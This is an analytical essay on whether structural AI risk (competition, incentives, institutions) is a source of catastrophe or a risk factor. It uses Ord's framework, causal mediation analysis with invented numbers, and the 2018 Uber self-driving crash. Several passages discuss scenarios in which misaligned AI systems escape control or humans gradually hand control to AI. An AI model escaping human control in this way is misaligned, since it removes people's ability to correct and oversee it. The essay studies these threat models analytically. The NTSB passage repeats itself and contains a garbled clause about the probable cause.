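# Is structural AI risk a source of catastrophe or a risk factor?

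## Sources, risk factors and structural risk

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises mainly from the conditions in which people and AI systems act: the incentives they face, the competition among them, and the rules and institutions around them. Researchers in AI governance began using the term in 2019 for harms that nobody intends and that don't result from a faulty machine. Two governments in an arms race, for example, would each rather spend the money on something else, but each arms because the other does, so replacing one defence minister changes very little.

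Conditions like these are a source of catastrophe if they can cause one themselves, and a risk factor if they only increase the likelihood or severity of other dangers, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or an AI system that escapes human control.

Part of the dispute concerns how the world works. Part of it concerns words that different writers use differently.

### Catastrophe, misuse, accident and misalignment

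Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Philosophers usually call this an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, adopt his definition and note that it covers unrecoverable social collapse, stagnation and dystopia as well as extinction.

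Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that writers have no uniform terminology for what makes an event an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, but excludes disasters that people could recover from. By this definition, the death toll alone does not determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. A war that killed a billion people might not qualify, because the survivors might be able to rebuild, while a world in which everybody lived comfortably but no human decision had any effect would qualify. This matters for structural risk because in some of its best-known scenarios humans lose control without mass death.

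Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the examples of fake video for political disruption and drones used as flying bombs. The paper uses "accident" to mean harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended. Its standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

Misalignment is an AI system acting against what its developer or user intends. It overlaps with accident, but "accident" suggests a glitch or an oversight, and a misaligned system may work extremely well toward a goal that nobody meant to give it. Writers also differ on how much alignment requires. On a weak definition, a system is aligned if it does what the company running it wants. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use a much stronger one, describing the alignment problem as ensuring that the values of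 advanced AI match those of our species. A trading system that makes its owners rich while slowly ruining everyone else would be aligned on the weak definition but not on theirs. The claim that structure could do harm "without misalignment" is therefore unclear unless it comes with a definition.

### The structural perspective

In 2019 most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe kept both categories but thought this division left out too much. Analysts who use it tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain often goes back much further and offers more places to intervene.

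Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Mobilisation ran on interlocking timetables, so a government had to commit quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which most states acted defensively and under uncertainty into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But the example still illustrates structural risk, because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they may have made the war more likely and larger.

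Taking a structural view of a technology means asking how it changes the situation people are in. It might blur the line between defence and attack, so that a cautious state looks like an aggressor, create a trade-off between a system's safety and its performance, or make a competition look winner-take-all. Social scientists call such features structure and contrast them with agency, meaning what a particular person or organisation chooses to do. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while preventing accidents means getting an engineer to be more patient, competent or cautious. Both approaches rest on the assumption that changing one agent would greatly reduce the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe instead assume that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk about the same.

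The 2019 essay compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The comparison can be extended to distinguish risk factors from sources. A slope that holds until a skier crosses it is a risk factor for avalanches, while one so loaded with snow that it will slide with nobody on it looks more like a source. The difference did not matter much for persuading policymakers to study structural conditions, and the essay leaves it open.

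AI and structure influence each other. AI can change incentives so that even well-meaning and competent decision-makers come under pressure to make costly or risky choices. The clearest example at the time was nuclear deterrence, which AI might unsettle by making hidden forces easier to find. Similarly, if AI strengthens cyberattack more than cyberdefence, states have more reason to break into each other's networks early and to escalate fast in a crisis. In the economy, AI that increases returns to scale favours big companies and may produce monopolies, and AI that makes it attractive to replace labour with capital displaces workers. None of these harms requires a malfunction or an obvious misuse.

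In the other direction, existing incentives shape how people build and deploy AI. An apparent accident may therefore have a structural cause. Before Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, for example, engineers had switched off an emergency brake for fear of looking worse than competitors. Competition between militaries is harder to address. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons carry accident risks, and expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives for everyone within a country at once, but no authority can do so between countries, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe call safety a political challenge as well as a technical one.

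Their argument is a good reason to look further up the causal chain, but it does not show that any of the earlier causes is sufficient for a catastrophe. In the nuclear example, they write that AI would have "elevated the risk of nuclear war", which describes a risk factor.

### A perspective or a class of risks?

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone draw on Zwetsloot's own explanations to interpret "structural" as a way of examining any risk, rather than a fixed class of risks. This involves looking for the incentives that make people, including competent and well-intentioned people, more likely to do things that end in harm. They argue that if structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural, or how much effort should go into reducing that part.

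A misuse risk can also have structural causes. For example, researchers gain reputation by publishing, publication spreads language models, and somebody uses one of them to produce misinformation in bulk. The user's malice and the researchers' incentives both contribute, so there is no clear basis for classifying the event as only misuse or only structural. Dividing risk into percentage shares requires categories that do not overlap. It is more useful to ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

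Clarke and Whittlestone point out that many hikers could set off the avalanche, so a policy aimed at hikers has to stop every one of them, whereas routing the trails over gentler ground deals with them all at once. They also allow that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes matter most, as long as that person states the definition and accepts that its boundaries are vague.

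Some dangers within the structural perspective hardly look like AI risks, because the proximate cause (the last event or decision before the harm) need not involve AI. For example, AI might speed up biotechnology, which somebody might then use to do great damage. Here AI acts through another hazard, so "risk factor" is the natural description.

Clarke and Whittlestone themselves describe a harder case for the pure "perspective" reading. In some stories of a slow takeoff, in which AI becomes more capable gradually, companies and governments hand over control bit by bit to increasingly advanced systems because anyone who refused would fall behind economically or militarily. Clarke and Whittlestone concede that this can happen without malice or incompetence, and so falls outside both misuse and accident. If they are right, some scenarios remain after misuse and accidents are excluded, and it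 is sensible to ask how probable those scenarios are.

It is less clear how much is left over. Clarke and Whittlestone first describe accidents as AI systems behaving in unintended ways, but when they discuss the slow-takeoff stories, they ask whether the people were incompetent. These conditions are different, because competent people can deploy a system that then does something nobody intended. A story may therefore involve no malice or incompetence and still involve a good deal of misalignment, and one of the stories they cite has "alignment failure" in its title.

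Clarke later had doubts about sorting cases this way at all. In the comments, a reader objected to describing the Uber case as an accident, since the engineers had presumably realised that they were making the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed, and wrote that when things go wrong the cause is malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture. Labelling an event by whichever was "mostly" responsible now seemed to Clarke an unnecessary abstraction. Another comment describes a finer scale from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about), and accident in the strict sense. This scale suits structural cases rather better, because a firm that sees a danger and goes ahead because its competitors will can be classed as reckless, rather than as malicious or the victim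 of an accident.

### Risk factors

Researchers usually divide existential risk by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. In 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a podcast interview about *The Precipice*, Ord described an existential risk as something that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. He then proposed dividing the same total another way, by asking how much of it would disappear if some general condition of the world went away.

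The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines an existential risk factor as a condition that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, citing Ord's book. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that the condition need not be an existential risk itself and that it may work by weakening humanity's ability to respond.

Ord took the idea from public health. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease sort ill health by illness, such as cancer or heart attacks. They also estimate how much ill health in total would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, so it isn't one of the categories, but it contributes to several of them. Calling it a risk factor in this sense does not imply that it is harmless in itself or causally remote, and a risk factor can be a very large cause of death.

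His main example is war between great powers. Suppose one could press a button and guarantee that no such war would happen over the next century. Countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and Ord guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would go. The contribution of a factor is then a subtraction:

P(catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its lowest possible level)

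Ord puts total existential risk over the century at one in six, or 16.7%. Reducing that by a tenth leaves 15%, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. The "present level" of the factor is the current threat of war, which changes over time. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Ord judged the nuclear situation markedly worse than anyone had anticipated while he was writing the book.

The subtraction puts risks and risk factors on the same scale. Ord thinks that asteroids pose far less than a 1% risk over a century, so by his numbers a diplomat who eases tension between the United States and China may be working on a bigger problem than someone who tracks asteroids. Other candidate risk factors are close to structural risk. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes Ord's list of stressors, which includes a breakdown in the international order.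 It also quotes his examples of security factors, the opposite of risk factors, which include strong institutions for avoiding existential risk.

Contributions measured in this way do not add up to 100%, because factors overlap. Suppose that a certain catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening, and that it can happen only if two companies are racing and their AI system is misaligned. Either ending the race or solving alignment would remove all 4 percentage points, so the two contributions add up to 8 points, twice the actual risk. This example illustrates Clarke and Whittlestone's objection to shares. One can say how much risk would disappear if the structure changed, or if misalignment were impossible, but these amounts are not separate parts of the total.

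The size of a risk factor also depends on the size of the risk it acts on. Ord is doubtful about many stories in which one disaster makes another more likely. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he puts the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at about one in 10,000 per century. If there were a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change that would multiply this risk by ten, the added risk would be only about one in 22,000. But if the strain of climate change on governments raised the risk from AI by just a tenth, the added risk would be about one percentage point, using Ord's estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI. By the same reasoning, competitive pressure on AI developers could be a large risk factor even if it made each developer only slightly less careful.

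All of these numbers are guesses, and Ord presents them as such. In *A critique of The Precipice*, produced for a red-teaming exercise, four writers praise the distinction between direct risks and risk factors but doubt the probabilities. They see no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead, and they disagree about whether rough numbers are better than none. The measure is still well defined, because it specifies which two probabilities to compare, but nobody can observe either of them.

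Ord himself worries that the concept of a risk factor is too broad. Almost anything people value, such as education, lowers existential risk a little, so people who already wanted to work on it can call their work risk reduction. It is tempting to use "structure" in the same way.

### What counts as a source

A risk factor can also be a source of catastrophe. Ord gives climate change roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe this century, and guesses that it contributes a further 0.1% to 1% as a risk factor. Great-power war can also be both. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, a forum post by poppinfresh (2022), describes three routes from great-power rivalry to catastrophe. Tension can obstruct cooperation against other risks, a war can leave civilisation too weak to survive the next disaster, and a war can kill everyone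 directly. The post estimates the chance of an extinction-level war before 2100 at between 0.1% and 1%.

Almost all of the risk in that model, however, depended on weapons that do not exist yet. If a war ends in extinction because one side used a new weapon, the war could be called the source of the catastrophe or a factor that made the weapon's use likelier. The events are the same either way, and the classification depends on whether one counts the weapon as part of the war or as a separate hazard. Structural risk from AI raises the same difficulty more acutely.

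The word "risk" has several meanings, so ordinary usage doesn't settle whether structural risk is a source of catastrophe or a risk factor. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, gives meanings including the cause of an unwanted event, the probability of the event, and that probability multiplied by the event's consequences. Her example of the first meaning is insufficient testing of AI models. Someone who calls a race between AI companies "a risk" in this sense means that it helps to cause harm, but that leaves open whether it could do so without a misaligned system or a malicious user.

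Risk management professionals use an even broader definition. ISO 31000, the field's international standard, defines a risk source as anything that alone or in combination can give rise to risk. Competition between AI developers can do so in combination with a dangerous system, as can weak regulation or a tight deadline. Under this definition, structure is trivially a source, and so is every risk factor, which leaves no dispute about how to classify structure. The definition suits a manager who wants a complete list of things to watch.

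The dispute over structural risk requires a narrower sense of "source", meaning something that can bring about a catastrophe without a separate hazard. Suppose that competitive pressure leads a company to skip a safety test, and the untested system then escapes control and kills people. The pressure was a risk factor, because the harm also required a misaligned system. Suppose instead that competitive pressure leads thousands of companies and ministries to replace human judgement with AI, each system does what its owner asks, and after some decades no group of humans can change course. The separate hazard is much harder to name in this case, and people who think that structure can be a source usually have something like this in mind.

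## Three tests for telling a source from a risk factor

Three tests could distinguish a source of catastrophe from a risk factor. The last-step test depends on the order of events. The one-agent test depends on whether changing a single person or system would have prevented the harm, and the remaining-risk test on whether structure would still add danger in a world without misuse or misalignment. The tests often give different results. Only the remaining-risk test directly addresses whether structure should count as a separate hazard, but it is the hardest to apply.

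### The last-step test

By the last-step test, structure is a source of catastrophe only if it is the final step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were criticizing analysts for looking only at the last step, not proposing a test. But this test fits the ordinary meaning of "directly causes", and it is easy to apply to a past event because it requires only a record of what happened and in what order. In the case of the skipped safety test, the final step is the AI system's escape, so competitive pressure counts as a risk factor, which seems right.

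Applied strictly, the test rules out structure as a source almost by definition, whatever the facts about AI. Structure is a standing condition rather than an event, and some person or machine always acts last. Even the slow replacement of human judgement consists of particular decisions, such as a ministry closing its last office of human reviewers.

The order of events is also a poor guide to what matters. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, describes a pandemic that decimates humanity, followed by a war that causes the permanent collapse of civilisation. The last-step test makes the war the source and the pandemic a risk factor. If the war had come first and the pandemic had killed the survivors, the labels would swap. *Existential Risk is a single category* describes a similar case in which nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse and an extremist group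 then ends the world with an engineered virus. It concludes that the question of which one to blame is neither well defined nor important.

Philosophers distinguish a proximate cause from a distal cause, which acts through the proximate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses the example of unprotected sex, which causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way. Unprotected sex is still a cause of AIDS, and a health campaign would be wrong to ignore it just because it comes early in the causal chain.

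The encyclopedia also notes that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the analyst includes. Infection looks like the direct cause of AIDS until somebody adds the destruction of immune cells as a step between them, and any other "last step" can be displaced in the same way.

### The one-agent test

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from highly capable AI, gives the clearest version of the one-agent test. It defines structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that no change to one person's conduct, or to one system's alignment or safeguards, would have prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the assumption that changing one agent often leaves the risk about the same. The DeepMind definition turns that assumption into a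 condition that a particular harm either meets or doesn't.

The test works well in clear cases. An arms race between many states meets the condition. A lone attacker who uses AI to design a weapon that nobody else wanted to build does not, because stopping the attacker would have prevented the harm.

The meaning of "one" is less clear. If the one person is a president who could have signed a treaty, even an arms race may fail the test. If every company runs copies of the same model, repairing "one system" changes thousands of deployments at once. So how much risk counts as structural depends partly on how concentrated power and technology are. This is sensible, but it means a risk's label can change while the incentives behind it stay the same.

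Later in the same paper, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over so long a period that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract them. A fast event can be structural by the one-agent wording but not by this one. If dozens of trading systems reacted to one another and crashed a market within minutes, altering any one of them might not have prevented the crash, but nobody would have had plenty of time to counteract its causes.

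People also use "structural" to mean that nobody is to blame. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, wrote that the word suggests to him a problem in the structure, with no specific person or organisation in the wrong. But someone can be to blame for harm that would have happened without them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), Billy and Suzy both want to break a neighbour's window. Billy says he will do it, so Suzy stays at home, and Billy breaks the window with a rock. Stopping Billy would not have saved the window, because Suzy would have thrown a rock instead. Nearly everybody still agrees that Billy's grievance caused the damage, and Billy is certainly to blame for it. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause acts before a backup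 that would have had the same effect.

Races between AI companies can have the same form. Suppose five competing companies are each about to release a system that will escape its control. The first release causes a catastrophe. If that company had been more careful, the second company's system would have caused one a month later, and so on. No change to a single company or system would have prevented the harm, so the harm passes the one-agent test and is structural. But every path to the catastrophe involves a misaligned system, so the race would have killed nobody if all five systems had been aligned.

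Passing the one-agent test therefore proves that a harm is structural, since reforming one agent is not enough to prevent it. It doesn't prove that structure is a source, because the harm may still depend on there being some misaligned system or malicious user. Testing for that requires imagining a world with none of them.

### The remaining-risk test

The remaining-risk test removes misuse and misalignment everywhere, then compares the risk of catastrophe under strong and weak structural pressure. The test can be stated exactly using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Researchers use it to measure how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator.

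Pearl (2013) explains the idea in *Direct and Indirect Effects* with a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy. Comparing women who take the pill with women who do not gives the total effect, which combines any harm from the drug itself with the benefit of fewer pregnancies. To isolate the direct effect, the part that does not pass through pregnancy, a researcher compares women with the same pregnancy status.

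For structural risk, let S be structural pressure, which can be high or low. Let M be 1 if misuse or misalignment occurs and 0 if neither does, and let C be catastrophe. Pressure may act on catastrophe through M, or by a path that avoids M, or both:

S → M → C

S → C

Pearl writes "do" for an intervention, meaning that somebody sets a variable to a value instead of merely observing it. The total effect of structure is

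P(C | do(S = high)) − P(C | do(S = low))

Here M responds to the pressure as it naturally would. Ord's measure of a risk factor is a subtraction of this kind, so it gives the size of a factor's contribution but not the route. The remaining-risk test uses what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, with M fixed at zero on both sides:

P(C | do(S = high, M = 0)) − P(C | do(S = low, M = 0))

Structure is merely a risk factor if its total effect on the risk of catastrophe is above zero and its effect without any misuse or misalignment is exactly zero. If the second effect is above zero, structure can raise the risk without misuse or misalignment.

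The numbers below are invented to illustrate the test. We assume that no hidden factor drives both M and C, so the ordinary conditional probabilities match the probabilities under intervention.

| Invented case | P(M) | P(C given M) | P(C without M) | Total P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| High pressure, risk factor only | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 |
| High pressure, also a source | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.069 |

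Under low pressure, misuse or misalignment has a 4% chance of occurring and leads to catastrophe half the time, for a total risk of 2%. High pressure raises the chance of occurrence to 10%, perhaps because companies test less, and the chance that catastrophe follows to 60%, perhaps because rival governments cannot agree on a response. The total risk triples to 6%. Structure is purely a risk factor in this example, because the risk is zero at either level of pressure when M is fixed at zero, meaning no misuse or misalignment occurs.

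*Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach*, an epidemiology paper, gives formulas that split such a rise into four parts. Of the four percentage points, 3 come from the hazard being more common, at its old deadliness (0.06 × 0.5). Greater deadliness adds 0.4 in the cases that would have occurred anyway (0.04 × 0.1) and 0.6 in the additional cases (0.06 × 0.1). The fourth part, the controlled direct effect, is zero.

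Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, in which the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change. Here, that means raising the pressure while misuse and misalignment stay as common as they were under low pressure. The natural direct effect is 0.4 percentage points, because the hazards that occur anyway become deadlier. This would be the right measure for a government that could stop competition from making dangerous systems more common but not from weakening the response to them. It is the wrong measure for identifying a source, because the additional catastrophes all still involve misuse or misalignment.

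The result also depends on the value at which M is fixed. According to *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020), there is one controlled direct effect for each possible value of the mediator. In this example, pressure has an effect of 10 percentage points (0.6 − 0.5) when M is fixed at 1, even though the outcome never occurs without M. The remaining-risk test requires fixing M at 0.

In the table's last row, high pressure also has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe when M does not occur, which is 90% of the time. This adds 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percentage points, and raises the total to 6.9%. Structure is now a source as well as a risk factor, but the new path adds less than a quarter of the 4 points that pressure already contributed through M. A pure risk factor can therefore matter more than a source, and calling structure "only" a risk factor doesn't mean it is a small problem.

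In the last row, reducing the pressure to its low level would cut the risk from 6.9% to 2%. Eliminating misuse and misalignment instead, while the pressure stayed high, would cut it to 1%, but no improvement in alignment or security could reduce that remaining 1%.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real catastrophe. Pearl notes that an experiment can estimate a controlled direct effect if the researcher randomises both the cause and the mediator, but nobody can randomly assign competitive pressure and misaligned AI to civilisations. The test still makes the disagreement precise. Somebody who thinks that structure is a source has to describe how it could do harm with M at zero and explain why that is more than a remote possibility.

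### Does the distinction collapse?

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* argues that there may not be much of a distinction to test for. Its first reason is mathematical. Suppose that X is an existential risk and Y is a risk factor for it, so that P(X given Y) is greater than P(X). It follows that P(Y given X) is greater than P(Y), because both statements are equivalent to

P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y)

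If being a risk factor just means raising a probability, then X is as much a risk factor for Y as Y is for X. The same thing, such as a pandemic, can also be both a source of catastrophe and a risk factor.

The mathematics is correct. If high and low pressure are equally likely in the first two rows of the table, somebody who learned only that a catastrophe had occurred should raise the probability that pressure had been high from 50% to 75%. But the catastrophe did not cause the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a barometer. Falling mercury raises the probability of a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the mercury down by hand does not cause a storm. Causation is about what would change if somebody intervened, so it has a direction, unlike correlation.

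A commenter on the post gives this reply too, crediting Pearl. Newton's law says that force equals mass times acceleration, but the equation doesn't identify force as the cause. Yet a person who pushes a sofa causes it to move. The commenter thinks the direction of causation comes from the difference between what does the manipulating and what is manipulated.

This answers the symmetry argument but doesn't fully establish the distinction, because risk factors and sources are both causes. If pressure leads to a misaligned system that leads to catastrophe, the pressure is a cause of the catastrophe under any intervention-based theory. To tell a source from a pure risk factor, we also have to fix the mediator, here the misaligned system, at zero and check whether the pressure still raises the chance of catastrophe.

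That step also deals with the puzzle of whether the pandemic or the war was "the" risk. That puzzle is about actual causation, meaning what was responsible for one particular outcome, while the question about structural risk is about general causation, meaning what a kind of condition can bring about. In the story, the pandemic and the war were both necessary and neither was sufficient, so each was a risk factor for the harm the other did. Whether wars in general could end civilisation in a world without pandemics is a separate question. If they could, war is both a source and a risk factor, as structure is in the last row of the table, but the two roles are still distinct.

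The commenter also replies that a "factor" is external only relative to the problem someone is working on. A specialist in biological weapons treats great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one. This concedes something to the post, since the labels do depend on where the analyst starts. But they aren't arbitrary, because once two people agree on which hazards to remove, the remaining risk doesn't depend on what either of them works on.

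*Existential Risk is a single category* objects on more practical grounds that the only useful question is how much something contributes to existential risk by any route. A reader replied that science works by isolating factors and that direct effects are much easier to reason about, but also noted that a climate policy that slowed economic growth might make matters worse by leaving societies less able to cope with the damage. The author took the climate example as support for the post, since someone who looked only at "risk from climate change" would approve such a policy without noticing that it raised total risk. People can still isolate factors while assessing the total.

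This seems right about how much structure matters, and the invented numbers support it. But the totals of 6% and 6.9% are so close that they obscure a difference that matters for planning. Completely preventing misuse and misalignment would end the danger in the first case but not in the second.

### What counts as misalignment, and as a separate hazard

The remaining-risk test is only as clear as the definition of M. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They interpret "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases the system could not put into words. But a system that does what its developer intends is not misaligned in their sense, even if thousands of such systems together produce a result nobody wanted. They say most failures of "multi-multi alignment", which involve many AI systems and many people, would count as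 mainly structural. Under this definition, the slow replacement of human judgement could pass the test.

Under a stronger definition, such as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's requirement that AI match the values of the species, much of it would not. Suppose the catastrophes without M in the last row of the table (0.9 percentage points) all count as misalignment under this definition. P(M) then rises to 0.109, P(C given M) rises to about 0.63, and P(C without M) falls to zero, while the total stays at 6.9%. The change in definition alone has turned structure from a source into a pure risk factor.

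Theories of causation normally require a cause and its effect to be distinct, so that neither is part of the other or logically entails it. If "aligned" means that humanity keeps control of its future, then a permanent loss of control is misalignment by definition, and the test can only give the answer "risk factor". A useful definition of M must therefore let someone check whether a system is misaligned without first knowing whether humanity loses control.

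M can also be too narrow. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing it, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line that needed repair. They think mistakes are most likely to be severe in a few settings, including military use, where competition may push states to deploy AI despite the risks. If M covers only misuse and misalignment, removing it leaves this kind of catastrophe possible, which makes structure look like a source. It makes more sense to include a faulty weapon in M, because it is as much a separate hazard as a misaligned one.

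Nuclear war raises the same problem on a larger scale. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of nuclear deterrence, the fighting need not involve any AI systems, nobody would have misused AI, and every system might have worked perfectly. Structure therefore passes the remaining-risk test if M contains only AI hazards. If M also includes nuclear war, removing everything in M removes structure's effect. Passing the test with only AI hazards in M shows that structure can raise the risk of catastrophe without misuse or misalignment. It does not show that structure is a source in the full sense, which requires raising that risk without any separate hazard.

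The list also needs a limit. Otherwise, someone could add "humans no longer make the important decisions" as one more pathway, remove that too, and conclude that structure never causes anything. One reasonable limit is to include only hazards that could arise and do their damage without the structural conditions. A single laboratory with no competitors could build a misaligned system, and states could fight a nuclear war without AI, so both belong on the list. A general handover of decisions under competitive pressure does not belong, because it is the structural process.

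## Competitive pressure on safety decisions

Competition can push a company to test less, or to switch off a safeguard that makes its product look worse than a rival's. These decisions cause harm only when there is another hazard that the tests or safeguard would have protected against. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is a small-scale example that investigators documented in unusual detail. Rivalry among the companies that build the most capable AI has much higher stakes but is less well documented.

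### The Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. The times and speeds below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

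| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman and responded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, presumed stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, presumed stationary and then presumed to be travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
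| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A gradual slowdown begins and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

The software detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated someone walking steadily across the road as an object that had just appeared. When it finally predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres from her. At that speed, with the hardest braking Uber allowed the software, the car needed about 27 metres to stop.

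Uber's engineers had also limited what the software could do in an emergency. If a situation called for hard braking, the software waited one second to check that the danger was real or to let the operator take over, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. It then braked hard only if that would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber turned both off while its own software was driving.

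The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard.

Transport investigators already separate causes from the conditions behind them. After an Uber automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the "probable cause" as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving software because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. The Board attributed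 these three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Its other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not adequately oversee automated vehicle testing.

In the Board's account, structure is therefore a contributing factor, which is close to what "risk factor" means, but the label understates how much weight the investigators gave it. Uber had previously put two people in each car. Removing one gave the other more to do and took away a backup. The company could check on its operators afterwards but rarely did. The Board found that Uber's safety culture had helped create the conditions for the operator's long distraction. None of the Board's six recommendations concerned her. Five went to federal and state authorities or to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and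 one to Uber.

The role of competition is harder to establish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed the disabled brake to fear of looking worse than competitors. Uber told the investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. It had earlier said that it wanted to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which summarises the Board's first report. Journalists reported later in 2018 that managers had also wanted a smooth demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. These explanations are compatible, since needless hard braking would make the ride unpleasant and also make the company look bad. But the Board made no finding about rivals or about the chief executive. There is strong evidence that Uber's safety culture was weak, but the evidence that competition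 caused this is mostly second-hand.

This crash also fails the one-agent test, because changing one person or one system would probably have prevented it. The operator could have watched the road. Better software might also have been enough. Uber said its revised system would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

The case for a structural cause is stronger for crashes of this kind in general than for this one crash. If several companies are testing cars with one operator each, under weak state oversight and pressure to show progress, replacing one operator prevents one death but leaves the next almost as likely. That would explain why the Board addressed most of its recommendations to authorities that could change the conditions for every company. Even then, the pressure causes deaths only through a failing system, because the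 wish for a smooth ride would not lead to deaths if the cars reliably recognised pedestrians.

### Whether to call it an accident

The NTSB published its findings as an "accident report". David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to using that word for foreseeable harms. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argues that "accident" absolves the people who build and deploy a technology, because it suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, when in fact they failed to take an obvious risk seriously. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the discussion below the post. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests a villain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are only somewhat selfish, and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI negligently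 unless regulation stops them, and thinks that most existential risk from AI is structural in the way that climate change is.

Rohin Shah replied that people can call something an accident and still blame somebody for it, as they blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but he worried that people who think of a disaster as an accident may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will keep pushing developers toward less caution.

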